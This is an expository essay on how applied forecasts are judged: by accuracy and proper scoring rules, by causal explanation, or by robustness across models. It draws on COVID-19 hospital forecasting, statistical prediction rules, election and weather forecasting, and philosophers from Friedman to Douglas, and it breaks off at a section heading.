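# Accuracy, explanation and robustness in applied forecasting

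## What forecasters mean by accuracy, explanation and robustness

A forecast, or prediction, is a claim about an outcome that nobody has observed yet. It can be a value (4% inflation next year), a probability (a 30% chance of recession) or a range (between 200 and 500 hospital admissions a day). Applied forecasters make such claims for people who have to act on them. Epidemiologists forecast hospital admissions, economists forecast growth and prices, climate scientists forecast warming, and researchers in a younger field try to forecast what AI systems will be able to do and how much harm they might cause.

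Applied forecasters, and the philosophers who study their work, disagree about what makes a forecast good enough to act on. Some consider only how accurate forecasts turn out to be. Others also want an explanation, meaning an account of what causes one outcome rather than another. Still others distrust any single forecast and want something "robust", a word with at least four meanings.

### One question, three kinds of answer

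In March 2020, officials in New York State needed to know how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients would need in the coming weeks. The state had 53,000 beds, and on 22 March Governor Andrew Cuomo said it could need 110,000. Fewer than 19,000 people were in hospital with the disease at the peak in early April, according to ProPublica's *How America's Hospitals Survived the First Wave of the Coronavirus*.

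One way to answer the question is to fit a curve, as the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington did in the first version of its model. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* (Findl and Suárez, 2021) describes the method in detail. The IHME team fitted an S-shaped function to recorded deaths, with three adjustable numbers: how fast deaths grow, when the growth starts to slow, and the final total. The team estimated the effect of social distancing on the date of the peak using data from Wuhan, the only place where a whole epidemic had been observed to rise and fall. It then estimated the number of hospital beds needed from the number of deaths. Early data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, suggested more than 11 hospital patients for every death, and IHME based its first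 bed estimates on that ratio. In its 1 April figures, IHME projected that more than 70,000 New Yorkers would be in hospital within days, as Pulse Uganda's *Virus Deaths Mount, but New York Avoids Predicted Surge at Hospitals* reported.

Columbia University's modellers worked from the causes of transmission. Their type of model, known as SEIR, divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infected, and recovered or dead, sets the rates at which people move between these groups, and computes the epidemic day by day. Fewer contacts mean a lower rate of infection, so modellers can estimate the effect of a given cut in contacts. The list of models that CDC (2020) issued in April shows that Columbia ran cuts of 20%, 30% and 40%. What Newsday (2020) called Columbia's "nightmare" projection was 136,000 people in hospital in New York City alone. In England, *EpiBeds* added separate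 hospital pathways to such a model for patients who recover, die or move to intensive care, and provided the National Health Service with weekly forecasts of occupied beds.

A third option is to run several models and report the range they cover together. English modellers did this from August 2020 to project the next four to six weeks. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* (Manley, Bayley and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, which needed at least three models. Each model produced a probability distribution for a quantity such as occupied beds on a given day, and the combined distribution was their equally weighted average. Some of the models represented transmission and immunity, while others extended patterns in the data. The group stopped at six weeks because performance fell sharply beyond that.

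IHME's early model is an example of a purely predictive model, which its builders use to forecast well without claiming that it represents the causes at work. Findl and Suárez compare it to Kepler's laws, which give the positions of the planets from the pattern of earlier positions but don't explain what moves them. Causal beliefs did influence the model's design, since the IHME team included social distancing as a variable because they believed it had a causal effect. But nothing in the fitted curve corresponds to a person infecting another person. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, makes the same distinction based on what a statistical model is used for. Researchers use explanatory modelling to test causal hypotheses and predictive modelling to predict new observations, for which the model need not mirror the causes. She warns against assuming that a model that does one well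 also does the other well.

### Accuracy, calibration and sharpness

Accuracy is how close forecasts are to outcomes. The kind that matters is out-of-sample accuracy, measured on outcomes the modeller did not use to build the model, because a flexible enough curve will match almost any past record. For a forecast that gives one value, the usual measure is the average gap between forecast and outcome, in the forecast's own units, such as beds or deaths.

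Forecasts that state their own uncertainty should also be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Similarly, a 95% range should contain the outcome 95 times in 100. Findl and Suárez report a check that IHME's early forecasts failed, with the next day's deaths falling outside the 95% range 70% of the time. This calibration failure is separate from any error in the central figure.

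Sharpness is how narrow a forecast is. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that sharpness depends only on the forecast, while judging calibration also requires the outcomes. A forecaster who uses the distribution of past 4 July temperatures in Seattle to forecast the next one will be well calibrated but rather uninformative. Gneiting and Raftery therefore advise forecasters to be as sharp as possible "subject to calibration".

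In practice, it is hard to make a forecast range both narrow and likely to contain the outcome. Before mid-March 2020, Nathaniel Hupert, of Cornell's disaster preparedness institute, estimated that New York State's hospitals would hold between 13,800 and 61,000 COVID-19 patients at the peak. The actual figure fell within that range, but the lower estimate was about a quarter of the state's beds and the upper one exceeded all of them, so an official could have read the range as a reason to build or as a reason to wait. In England, Manley and colleagues found that the models with the narrowest ranges for hospital admissions contained the true figure least often, while the combined forecast had some of the widest ranges and the best coverage overall. Its ranges for deaths were, if anything, too wide.

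### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a mark. Write *p* for the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, and *y* for what happens, with *y* = 1 if the event occurs and *y* = 0 if it does not. The Brier score is

(p − y)²

and is a penalty, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what in fact happened: ln *p* if the event occurs, ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Signs differ between authors. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, as here for the logarithmic score, while Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, put a minus sign in front and treat it as a penalty.

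Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a region will run out of hospital beds within six weeks. If it does, the Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the logarithmic score is ln 0.7 = −0.357. If it does not, the scores are (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and ln 0.3 = −1.204. The table compares this forecast with some others.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event happens | Log, event does not happen |
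|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.357 | −1.204 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.105 | −2.303 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.010 | −4.605 |

The two scoring rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier penalty can never exceed 1, but the logarithmic score falls without limit as the forecaster approaches certainty in something false. Waghmare and Ziegel note that, among forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

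Both rules are also proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. The proof for the Brier score is short. Let a forecaster believe that the chance is *q* and announce *p*. Her expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her announcement affects only the term (p − q)², which is smallest, at zero, when p = q. If she believes 70% and says so, she expects a penalty of 0.21; if she says 90% to get the ministry's attention, she expects 0.25. Her expected logarithmic score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which also has its only maximum at p = q. She expects a score of −0.611 if she says 70% and −0.765 if she says 90%.

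Some natural-looking rules fail this test, including the absolute loss, which is the distance between *p* and *y*. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, lists it alongside the other two. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a loss of 0.42 if she reports 70% but only 0.30 if she reports 100%, so she does best by overstating her confidence.

Waghmare and Ziegel stress that two proper scoring rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is, so whoever picks the rule also decides which errors count most. A single score cannot separate skill from luck. The forecaster who said 70% and saw no shortage has a penalty of 0.49 but may have been exactly right about the chance. That requires an average over many forecasts, and Gneiting and Raftery add that two averages are directly comparable only if both forecasters faced the same set of cases.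 Ranges, very rare events and distant outcomes need additional tools.

### Four meanings of "robust"

Scientists often call a result robust when it stays the same across different models, methods or assumptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* gives the example of more than two dozen reconstructions of past temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere, made with various statistical methods and natural records such as tree rings and ice cores. The reconstructions differ in detail but support the same conclusion, that the late twentieth century was probably the warmest period of the past 1,400 years.

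A *robust method* is one that keeps working when conditions change. Manley and colleagues use the word this way when they call their combined forecast more robust than any of its component models. Between November 2021 and December 2022, one variant of the virus replaced another, and individual models did well in one wave and badly in the next. The combination was often not the best forecast in a given week, but no single model beat it consistently, and its worst relative score was better than any other model's worst.

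A *robust range* is wide enough to contain the truth even though the models behind it are wrong in some respect. Such a range is hard to produce when a model has the wrong form, because adjusting its parameters cannot remove the resulting error, called structural model error. A range that comes from varying the parameters of one model therefore doesn't account for this error. IHME's first curve, for example, was symmetric, so deaths had to fall as fast as they had risen. In several places they fell more slowly, and no choice of the curve's three parameters could reproduce that. On 27 March 2020, the upper limit of IHME's range for total deaths in New York was 26,444, but by 22 June 31,125 people had died.

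Last, a *robust decision* is one that turns out acceptably in all the futures considered. In early February 2020, before New York had found a case, the hospital chain Northwell Health spent $5 million on protective equipment, ventilators and laboratory supplies. These would be a great help if the virus came, and the chain would lose only a modest sum if it didn't. Field hospitals, by contrast, would be worth their cost only in the futures where ordinary hospitals overflowed. ProPublica cites an estimate that the US government spent at least $660 million on them, and nearly four months into the pandemic most had not treated a patient.

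A forecast can have one of these properties without having another. IHME and the Harvard Global Health Institute both overestimated how many people would need a bed. IHME used the CDC's early ratio, and Harvard used a hospitalisation rate observed in Wuhan. Their agreement did not make the estimates accurate, because both kinds of early data overstated the need. Conversely, Northwell's purchase made sense without any agreement between models.

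### Forecasts with and without an intervention

If Columbia's figure of 136,000 was a forecast of what would happen, it was too high by a factor of more than seven. Jeffrey Shaman, who directs the Columbia programme that built the model, rejected that reading. He told Newsday that the models "aren't forecasts, they're projections", because people's actions could still change the outcome. In his distinction, a forecast estimates how many beds the region will need, allowing for whatever the government and the public decide to do, while a projection estimates how many it will need if they take a particular course, such as carrying on as before.

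Published figures mix the two. In the hospital forecasts that the CDC collected, the Columbia team assumed that distancing would change over the period, while the Georgia Institute of Technology team assumed that existing measures would stay in place. According to Mother Jones (2020), Imperial College London projected about 2 million US deaths with no countermeasures, 1 million with some and 200,000 with stringent ones. Each of these three figures assumes a different level of countermeasures, so events could test at most one of them.

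This affects scoring, since a forecast that assumes a policy can be right or wrong only where the policy is followed. The English modellers assumed that nothing would change except the population's immunity, so that ministers could see where current policy led. Manley and colleagues could still score the results as ordinary forecasts because no legal restrictions were in force for almost all of their period. Modellers can also use such an assumption to excuse a wrong forecast. Mother Jones and Cuomo both attributed New York's shortfall largely to countermeasures and the public's compliance with them. These surely contributed, but IHME had included distancing from its first version, and distancing does not explain why its ratio of hospital patients to deaths later dropped from more than 11 to about four. IHME's director said the ratio fell because doctors at first admitted anyone they suspected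 of having the disease and later admitted only the very sick.

The two questions also need different evidence. *Prediction in epidemiology and medicine* (Fuller, Broadbent and Flores, 2015) gives the example of a man called Sam, who probably will not have a stroke whether or not he smokes. Anyone can infer this from the low rates of stroke among people like him. Predicting that smoking will *cause* strokes in a large population of such people also requires reasons to think that the association between smoking and stroke is causal and that it applies to them. Without such reasons, a prediction can go wrong. Obese people, for example, may die at a higher rate, but the effect of reducing obesity depends on how people lose the weight, and exercise and amphetamines may have very different results.

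### Three positions

On the accuracy view, a forecast deserves trust to the extent that its maker or method has a good out-of-sample record, even if no one can explain that record. On the explanatory view, people who act on a forecast need both a good record and a causal explanation of why the predicted outcome should occur. On the robustness view, forecasters should replace a single forecast with a range that holds up across models and assumptions, and decision-makers should look for a choice that is acceptable across that range.

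## The case for judging forecasts by accuracy alone

The accuracy view appeals most in fields where forecasters have no trustworthy theory, or have one that forecasts badly. Economists, psychologists and philosophers of science have defended versions of it. These range from the mild claim that a model with false assumptions can still be a good model to the strict claim that forecasters should be judged only by their record.

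### Friedman on unrealistic assumptions

Economic models often assume things that are plainly false, for example that markets are perfectly competitive or that firms calculate how to maximise their profits. In a 1953 essay on the methodology of economics, Milton Friedman argued that this is no objection to the models, because no theory has fully realistic assumptions. In his view, assumptions only have to be good enough approximations for the purpose at hand, and economists can test this only by checking whether the theory predicts accurately enough.

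His physical example is the formula s = ½gt², which gives the distance *s* that a body falls in time *t* in a vacuum, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch. Nobody can tell from that number alone whether the pressure is close enough to zero for the formula to work, because it works well for a ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather.

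Friedman's examples involve two kinds of falsehood, as Hoyningen-Huene (2021) points out in *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics" ("F53")*. The model of the falling ball is an idealisation, which a physicist can bring closer to the truth step by step, for instance by adding air resistance. In other examples Friedman replaces the real process with a different one. He treats an expert billiards player as if she solved equations before each shot, and a firm as if it worked out its best course rationally. No series of corrections leads from the imaginary calculation to what the player or the firm really does. Physicists have made similar substitutions. They modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, and the model was good enough to use in building the first atomic bombs.

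On a weak reading, Friedman claims that false assumptions do not disqualify a theory that predicts well enough. On the standard reading, he is an instrumentalist, who regards theories purely as tools for producing correct predictions and thinks it makes no sense to ask whether they are true. In one notorious sentence he seems to go further still: "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". The philosopher Uskali Mäki has pointed out that, taken literally, this would recommend a theory in which businesses try to maximise their losses. Friedman did add in a footnote that unrealistic assumptions do not guarantee a significant theory.

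Hoyningen-Huene argues that the sentence does not fit instrumentalism either, since an instrumentalist has no reason to care whether assumptions are realistic. He takes Friedman to be praising theories that isolate the few factors that matter to a problem. If that is right, Friedman only partly supports the accuracy view. Friedman lets forecasters simplify, but choosing the factors that matter already requires some idea of how the thing being forecast works.

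### Why forecasts test a model better than past data

Instrumentalists usually count a theory's implications for past events among its predictions. *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics*, by the philosopher Robert Northcott, gives forecasters a reason to be stricter. Suppose the dollar rose today. Far fewer people will have forecast the rise than can offer an explanation afterwards. They might say that traders expected higher interest rates, manufacturing figures were good, there was political trouble abroad, or speculators were taking profits. These explanations all fit the rise equally well, so the rise is no reason to prefer any of them.

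The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let E be the evidence, H a hypothesis and H* a rival. How far E favours H over H* depends on the ratio

p(E | H) / p(E | H*),

the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H* is true. When both hypotheses were fitted to the rise after it happened, both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and the evidence favours neither. Now suppose that one model had given the rise an 80% chance in advance and its rival 50%. The ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which is weak evidence. But if the same thing happened on ten independent occasions, the ratios would multiply to about 110. The natural logarithm of each ratio is also the difference between the two models' logarithmic scores, here −0.223 − (−0.693) = 0.47. Adding up logarithmic scores over a long record is therefore a way of adding up evidence for one forecaster over another.

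Northcott allows exceptions. Germany's hyperinflation of 1923 has only one plausible explanation, the rapid growth of the money supply, so economists can accept it without a successful forecast. Astronomers also don't need a successful forecast to work out the mass of a newly discovered moon from the movements of nearby objects, because nobody disputes the theory of gravity they use.

Economists can also reduce the number of rival models artificially, by taking seriously only those in which everyone behaves rationally. Friedman lost out this way. In 1963 he and Anna Schwartz offered an explanation of the link between money and national income in which people suffer from "money illusion". In 2000 Jess Benhabib and Roger Farmer offered an explanation with perfectly rational households. Both fit the aggregate data, but the newer model won acclaim because it met the profession's standards of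 theory, not because it had predicted better.

A strict test of accuracy can leave a field with few useful forecasts. Northcott cites evidence that forecasts of economic growth more than 18 months ahead do no better than assuming today's growth rate will continue, and that they had not improved in 50 years. On the accuracy view, an official planning two years ahead should assume the current rate will continue, however good economists' reasons for predicting otherwise.

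### Simple formulas against experts

The largest body of evidence for the accuracy view comes from psychology. Bishop and Trout (2002), in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, build their case on statistical prediction rules. Such a rule is a mechanical procedure that turns a few measured cues into a prediction. The commonest kind is a weighted sum,

P = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + w₄c₄,

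where each *c* is a cue and each *w* its weight. A well-known example predicts the auction price of mature red Bordeaux from the age of the vintage and the weather in the year the grapes grew. Its makers chose the weights that best fitted past prices, and the rule accounts for 83% of the variation in price. It does not involve tasting the wine.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in which experts and statistical rules made predictions from the same evidence. The rules did at least as well as the experts, and usually better. Later researchers found the same for criminal reoffending, academic performance, brain damage and the success of electroshock therapy. In 1986 Meehl wrote that hardly half a dozen of the scores of such studies even weakly favoured the expert. Experts did not outperform the rules even when they were given the rules' predictions.

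The average advantage is smaller than this may suggest. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The formula is still preferable in those cases because it is usually cheaper and anyone can check it.

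The formula does not need carefully chosen weights. In predicting human behaviour, the best cues are only fairly informative and tend to overlap, so changing their weights makes little difference as long as each has the right sign. Adding the cues with equal weights, once they are on a common scale, predicts about as well. This suggests that experts do worse than formulas mainly because they combine information less well. They remain useful for choosing the cues and sometimes for measuring them. For example, the rule for electroshock therapy includes a clinician's rating of how much insight patients have into their own condition.

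Bishop and Trout argue that people treat the sense of understanding as a sign of knowledge, though it is a poor one. This sense is the feeling that an account is coherent and that one has grasped why something happens. For example, interviewers feel that they understand a candidate, but admissions and hiring officers make less accurate predictions after an unstructured interview than without one. In another experiment, people answered questions about common causes of death and gave odds that their answers were right. At odds of 100 to 1, or about 99%, they were right only 73% of the time. Under the Brier score, someone who says 99% and is right 73% of the time has an average penalty of about 0.265, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering "50%" every time.

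Bishop and Trout advise committing to the rule with the best record and resisting the urge to override it, just as an alcoholic does better to stay out of the bar than to sit in it thinking of reasons not to drink. They admit one difficulty, the broken-leg problem. A formula may predict very well how often a man goes to the cinema, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. In experiments, however, experts who were allowed to override a formula found exceptions too often, and did worse than if they had left it alone. Bishop and Trout therefore recommend overriding a rule only in very unusual circumstances.

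These findings are strong evidence against trusting an expert for sounding insightful, but they don't show that causal knowledge is useless. A broken leg is a reason to discard the formula that predicts a man's trips to the cinema because people know the injury makes it hard to get there, while the formula's record doesn't show that this week will be different. Most of the studies also concern problems where researchers had many similar past cases to fit a rule to, which forecasters of a new disease or technology may not have.

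### Northcott's argument that explanation needs prediction

Northcott (2017) argues in *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?* that science cannot fall back on explaining elections, economies and societies if they are too complicated to predict. Many scientists and philosophers have concluded from poor forecasts that it should do so, by developing theories of the mechanisms at work.

Northcott argues that a model gives a causal explanation of an outcome only if it identifies causes that were really at work, and that scientists need empirical success to have reason to believe it has done so. Successful prediction is the most convincing kind, particularly where there are many competing models and plenty of room for rationalising after the event. In many field sciences, which study the world outside the laboratory, models drawn from theory do not have this success. Scientists who stick to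 them end up with neither predictions nor explanations, when a purely predictive model might have given them predictions. Northcott sets out the possibilities in a table.

| | Explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prediction | Newton's model of a falling cannonball | Poll aggregation, weather forecasting |
| Unsuccessful prediction | Empty | Election models built on economic "fundamentals" |

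Many theorists believe their work belongs in the empty cell. Northcott adds two qualifications. First, explaining a past event can sometimes substitute for forecasting it. A tennis player may fail to predict her win and still explain it afterwards by her opponent's injury. Second, a model can correctly identify a real cause even when it predicts badly because other causes interfere. But scientists then need other evidence for that cause, such as controlled experiments, and in field sciences they often have none.

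His first case is the 2012 US presidential election, in which Barack Obama beat Mitt Romney. On the morning of the vote, bookmakers' odds gave Romney about an 18% chance and the betting market Intrade gave him about 28%. Several aggregators, who forecast by combining opinion polls, did much better than the markets on the details. Three of the four best-known aggregators named the winner in all 50 states and the District of Columbia, and the aggregators' estimates of Obama's national share were within a few tenths of a percentage point of the result. An error common to all the polls would have shifted many states together, so the 51 results were not independent tests. But Northcott notes that the same forecasters also did well on Senate races, margins of victory and other elections.

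The aggregators' method took skill. A polling company has to correct its sample, because if three-quarters of the people it reaches are women, and women favour Obama, a bigger sample of the same kind will not help. The right correction depends on who will vote, which pollsters must infer from past elections. They make different choices, so some companies lean consistently towards one party. Mistakes in these corrections matter more than chance variation in who answers the phone. Almost a quarter of late polls miss the result by more than their stated margin of error, when chance alone would produce 5%. The aggregators weighted some polls more heavily than others, allowed for the usual fading of a candidate's boost after a party convention, and estimated the probability that all the polls were skewed against Romney.

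Political scientists who model "fundamentals" try to predict elections from causes that should matter in every election, such as economic growth and incumbency. Fewer than 20 elections have good enough data. The best models miss the incumbent party's share of the vote by 2 to 3 points on average, or about 5 points in the gap between the candidates, and often predict the wrong winner. Even the most heavily weighted model includes the president's approval rating, which comes from polls. Northcott doubts that the models identify even some of the causes, because different models reach roughly the same modest accuracy with different variables (growth in one, household income and military deaths in another), and nobody can rerun an election to test a single variable.

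His second case is weather forecasting. By 2012, a seven-day forecast was as reliable as a three-day forecast had been 20 years earlier. Northcott focuses on the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which at the time fed more than 10 million observations a day into a model that divided the atmosphere into 91 layers. Because small errors in the starting conditions can grow until they ruin a forecast, the centre ran the model about 50 times with slight variations and turned the spread of results into probabilities.

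The equations of fluid motion at the core of the model did not change. The data and the computers improved, and so did a set of extra terms whose form the equations do not determine. When ECMWF's modellers gave mountains a more realistic height in the part of the model that represents their drag on the wind, they cured one error over the Himalayas and the Rockies but made winds too strong elsewhere. They solved this by doubling the height, which was less realistic but produced better forecasts. They also tried including the exchange of heat between ocean and atmosphere, for which there were strong physical reasons, but set it aside because the results were slightly worse. In Northcott's account, the modellers drew on theory for changes to try and decided which to keep by how well the model forecast.

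This approach often left the modellers unable to say why a change had worked, because its effect depended on everything else in the model. There were exceptions, such as at ECMWF, where researchers had enough data to test whether changes to tropical convection and to ice clouds interfered with each other. They found that the two sets of changes mostly did not, so they could credit particular improvements to particular changes. Northcott takes this as evidence that explanations, where they exist, are found through successful prediction.

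Poll aggregation supports the accuracy view more strongly than weather forecasting does. Poll aggregators forecast well without explaining why people vote as they do. The weather forecasters computed almost everything from physical laws and relied on performance alone only when choosing the added terms (this does not apply to the machine-learned weather models that came later). The weather case therefore shows that accuracy should decide between versions of a model, but not that forecasters can do without causes.

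Northcott also points out that knowing how to intervene does not always require knowing the mechanism. Doctors use some chemotherapies whose effect is well established but whose mechanism is unknown. Governments have sold radio spectrum in auctions whose designers developed the rules by repeated testing and could not fully explain why they worked. In both cases people tested the intervention itself rather than relying on a correlation observed without intervening. But such successes are hard to transfer. Each new use needs a lot of fresh work, and a poll aggregator who succeeds in one election may fail in the next.

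### Fragile relations and the case worker

Northcott's book *Science for a Fragile World* (2025) is about this difficulty. Its central distinction, as Clarke (2026) explains in *Robert Northcott's Science for a Fragile World*, is between stable and fragile relations. A relation is stable if scientists can easily predict how it will vary from case to case, and fragile if they cannot predict this. The force between two electric charges is stable because it depends only on the size of the charges and the distance between them. A physicist can therefore calculate it anywhere, even when other forces make the overall motion hard to predict.

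The effect of a national lockdown on the spread of a disease, for example, probably depends on earlier infections, testing, trust in government, household size, how many people can work from home, whether the state pays people to isolate, and much else. Some complicated theory may cover all of this correctly, but nobody has good grounds for believing any particular one, and Northcott thinks it wishful to expect that anyone will.

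Where relations are stable, a scientist can work as a "stability theorist", taking a general theory and filling in the details of each case. Where relations are fragile, Northcott wants scientists to be "case workers", who investigate each case closely and use theories only as a source of ideas. To estimate the effect of a lockdown, a stability theorist would use a general model of lockdowns, while a case worker would find out what people in this country are doing, and are likely to do, at this point in the epidemic.

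This is no longer a defence of accuracy alone. The case worker wants to know whether this lockdown worked, or will work, which is a question about causes. A country has few lockdowns, and they differ from one another, so there may be no record of similar forecasts to score. Purely predictive models are also fragile, because they depend on past correlations continuing to hold. If the effect of a lockdown changes unpredictably between countries, a formula fitted to ten of them may fail in the eleventh for the same reason the theory does. Northcott still holds that empirical success comes first, but in these cases the evidence of success has to come partly from local causal knowledge.

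Clarke recommends the book but notes that Northcott does not explain why the evidence from methods such as interviews and "process tracing", in which political scientists reconstruct how an event came about, justifies the causal conclusions drawn from it. Northcott praises work that uses these methods. This gap is serious for the accuracy view. Anyone can check a long series of probability forecasts with a proper scoring rule, but the book offers no comparable check on whether a case worker has understood a case. Without one, an official may end up trusting an expert's sense of understanding, which Bishop and Trout warned against. Clarke points to other philosophers and political scientists who have begun to work out standards for judging evidence from these methods.

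Currie (2026), in a review also called *Science for a Fragile World*, raises a different objection, that by concentrating on prediction and single events, Northcott undervalues theories that explain patterns. His example is tidepools. Nobody can predict which animals will turn up in a given pool, because a stray sea snake may change everything. But if larger pools generally hold more species, a general theory might explain why, since larger pools catch more animals and offer more varied places to live. The theory would still give little help with any one pool. Currie expects Northcott to answer that such a pattern is itself a stable relation, or that it is a statistical mirage. The first answer seems right to me by definition, but accepting it means granting that forecasters may be able to rely on a general theory for an average or a trend even when it is no guide to the individual case.

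### Forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored experts' political and economic forecasts, which had seldom been done before. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on such matters for a living. They typically divided 100% between three outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. Tetlock measured their calibration and how well their probabilities distinguished events that happened from those that did not. On average, the experts did about as well as someone giving each outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the past. Experts who relied on one big theory did worse than those who drew on many, which is roughly what Northcott would expect in a fragile world.

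Tetlock and Barbara Mellers then led the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a leader losing office by a given date. They could revise their estimates as news came in, and the project computed Brier scores across the days each question was open. Forecasters often discussed their reasons with teammates, but their scores depended only on the probabilities they gave and the outcomes.

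Each year the project named the top 2% "superforecasters". Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% kept their place the following year, whereas most would have lost it if they had merely been lucky. That persistence is the main reason people came to trust a scored record without asking for an argument. When the project combined forecasts, it therefore gave more weight to people with better records, whatever their reasons were. An intelligence analyst could use the resulting probability without knowing how any of the volunteers had reached their forecasts.

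That authority depends on having many questions that resolve soon enough to score, and most of IARPA's resolved within about a year. In Tetlock's earlier study, accuracy fell towards chance for events five years away. Forecasters with excellent short-term records later took part in a tournament on the risk of human extinction by 2100, but they had no comparable record on such questions.

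## The case for requiring an explanation behind a forecast

When a forecaster has no record on similar questions, people who have to act on the forecast need another reason to trust it, and the obvious one is an explanation of why the outcome should occur. In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim made a much stronger claim, that explaining an event and predicting it are logically the same. Few philosophers believe this now, but the modern case for requiring explanations grew out of the argument over it.

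### The symmetry thesis

Hempel and Oppenheim held that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the particular conditions at the time. *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (Douglas, 2009) gives the example of a cannonball, whose path a physicist can deduce from Newton's laws and the way the gunner fires it. The same deduction predicts the path before the gunner fires and explains it after the ball has landed. The idea that one deduction can do both became known as the symmetry thesis. Hempel and Oppenheim added that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone who had it in time could have used it to predict the event.

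If every sound forecast from laws already contained an explanation, the accuracy view and the explanatory view would have little to disagree about, at least where forecasters work from laws. But forecasting and explaining can each occur without the other. A falling barometer, for example, is a good sign of rain, and anyone can deduce the forecast from a regularity ("when the barometer falls, it usually rains"). Yet the barometer does not explain the rain. Low air pressure affects both, and jamming the needle would not prevent the rain.

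Michael Scriven argued in 1959 that evolutionary biologists explain without predicting. They can attribute a species' extinction to a change in its surroundings that nobody could have foreseen. His medical example was paresis, a form of brain damage that occurs only in people with untreated syphilis. Syphilis therefore explains a patient's paresis. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop it, so before the symptoms appeared, a doctor would have done better to predict that the patient would not get paresis.

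By the late 1960s most philosophers had given up Hempel and Oppenheim's thesis that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. Douglas thinks they gave up too much. Hempel and Oppenheim had also written in 1948 that explanation matters in science because it helps people anticipate new events and gain some control over their surroundings, though Hempel cut that paragraph when he reprinted the paper in 1965. The counterexamples to the thesis show that a good forecast need not explain anything and that a good explanation need not have made the event predictable, but they don't show that explanations are useless for forecasting.

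### Explanations as a source of new predictions

Douglas begins with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that can predict everything perfectly. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1978 that even the demon would want explanations, though he later wrote that it would have no occasion to ask why. Douglas answers that the world is too complicated for people, unlike the demon, to keep track of fact by fact, so they use explanations to work out what to expect in new situations. These predictions then test the explanation. Contrary to the symmetry thesis, an explanation need not have predicted the event it explains, but it must lead to further predictions that someone can check.

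She replies to Scriven that evolutionary theory may not have allowed anyone to foresee a particular extinction, but biologists use it to predict which fossils they will find in rocks of a given age and how similar the genes of two species will be. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots is also a causal explanation, but it leads to no predictions, or only to ones that quickly fail.

Her astronomical examples show that an explanation also helps forecasters find the source of an error. Uranus departed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newtonian mechanics. Because the calculation had identifiable parts, they could look for the faulty one, and they found that they had left out a planet, Neptune. When Mercury also departed from its calculated path, the fault was in Newton's law of gravity. Someone who had merely fitted a curve to past positions would have known that the forecast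 was wrong, but not where to look for the mistake.

Douglas shares Trout's distrust of the sense of understanding, and extends it to the "lovely" explanations favoured by the philosopher Peter Lipton, those that would give the most understanding if they were true. "Something about the planet is changing" is a very likely but useless explanation of a rise in global temperature. "Greenhouse gases are trapping more heat" is lovelier and riskier. Douglas sees its loveliness as a reason to test the explanation, because it has more consequences that could turn out false.

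Some philosophers value explanation more than prediction. In *Why novel prediction matters*, Douglas and Magnus report that David Harker regards successful prediction as only a sign of explanatory power, and that he thinks scientists can ignore predictive success when they can judge the explanation directly. Douglas and Magnus disagree, because successful prediction is also evidence that a scientist has not overfitted by matching the random errors in past data along with the real pattern. Statisticians have formulas that guard against overfitting by penalising complicated models, but these formulas rest on their own assumptions.

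Douglas's argument gives a forecaster with a long and excellent record little reason to look for an explanation. It matters more for forecasts that will take decades to resolve, because an explanation may have consequences that people can check sooner. For example, if greenhouse gases are warming the Earth's surface, the upper atmosphere should be cooling, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Climate scientists have already observed this cooling.

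### Broadbent's test for a good prediction

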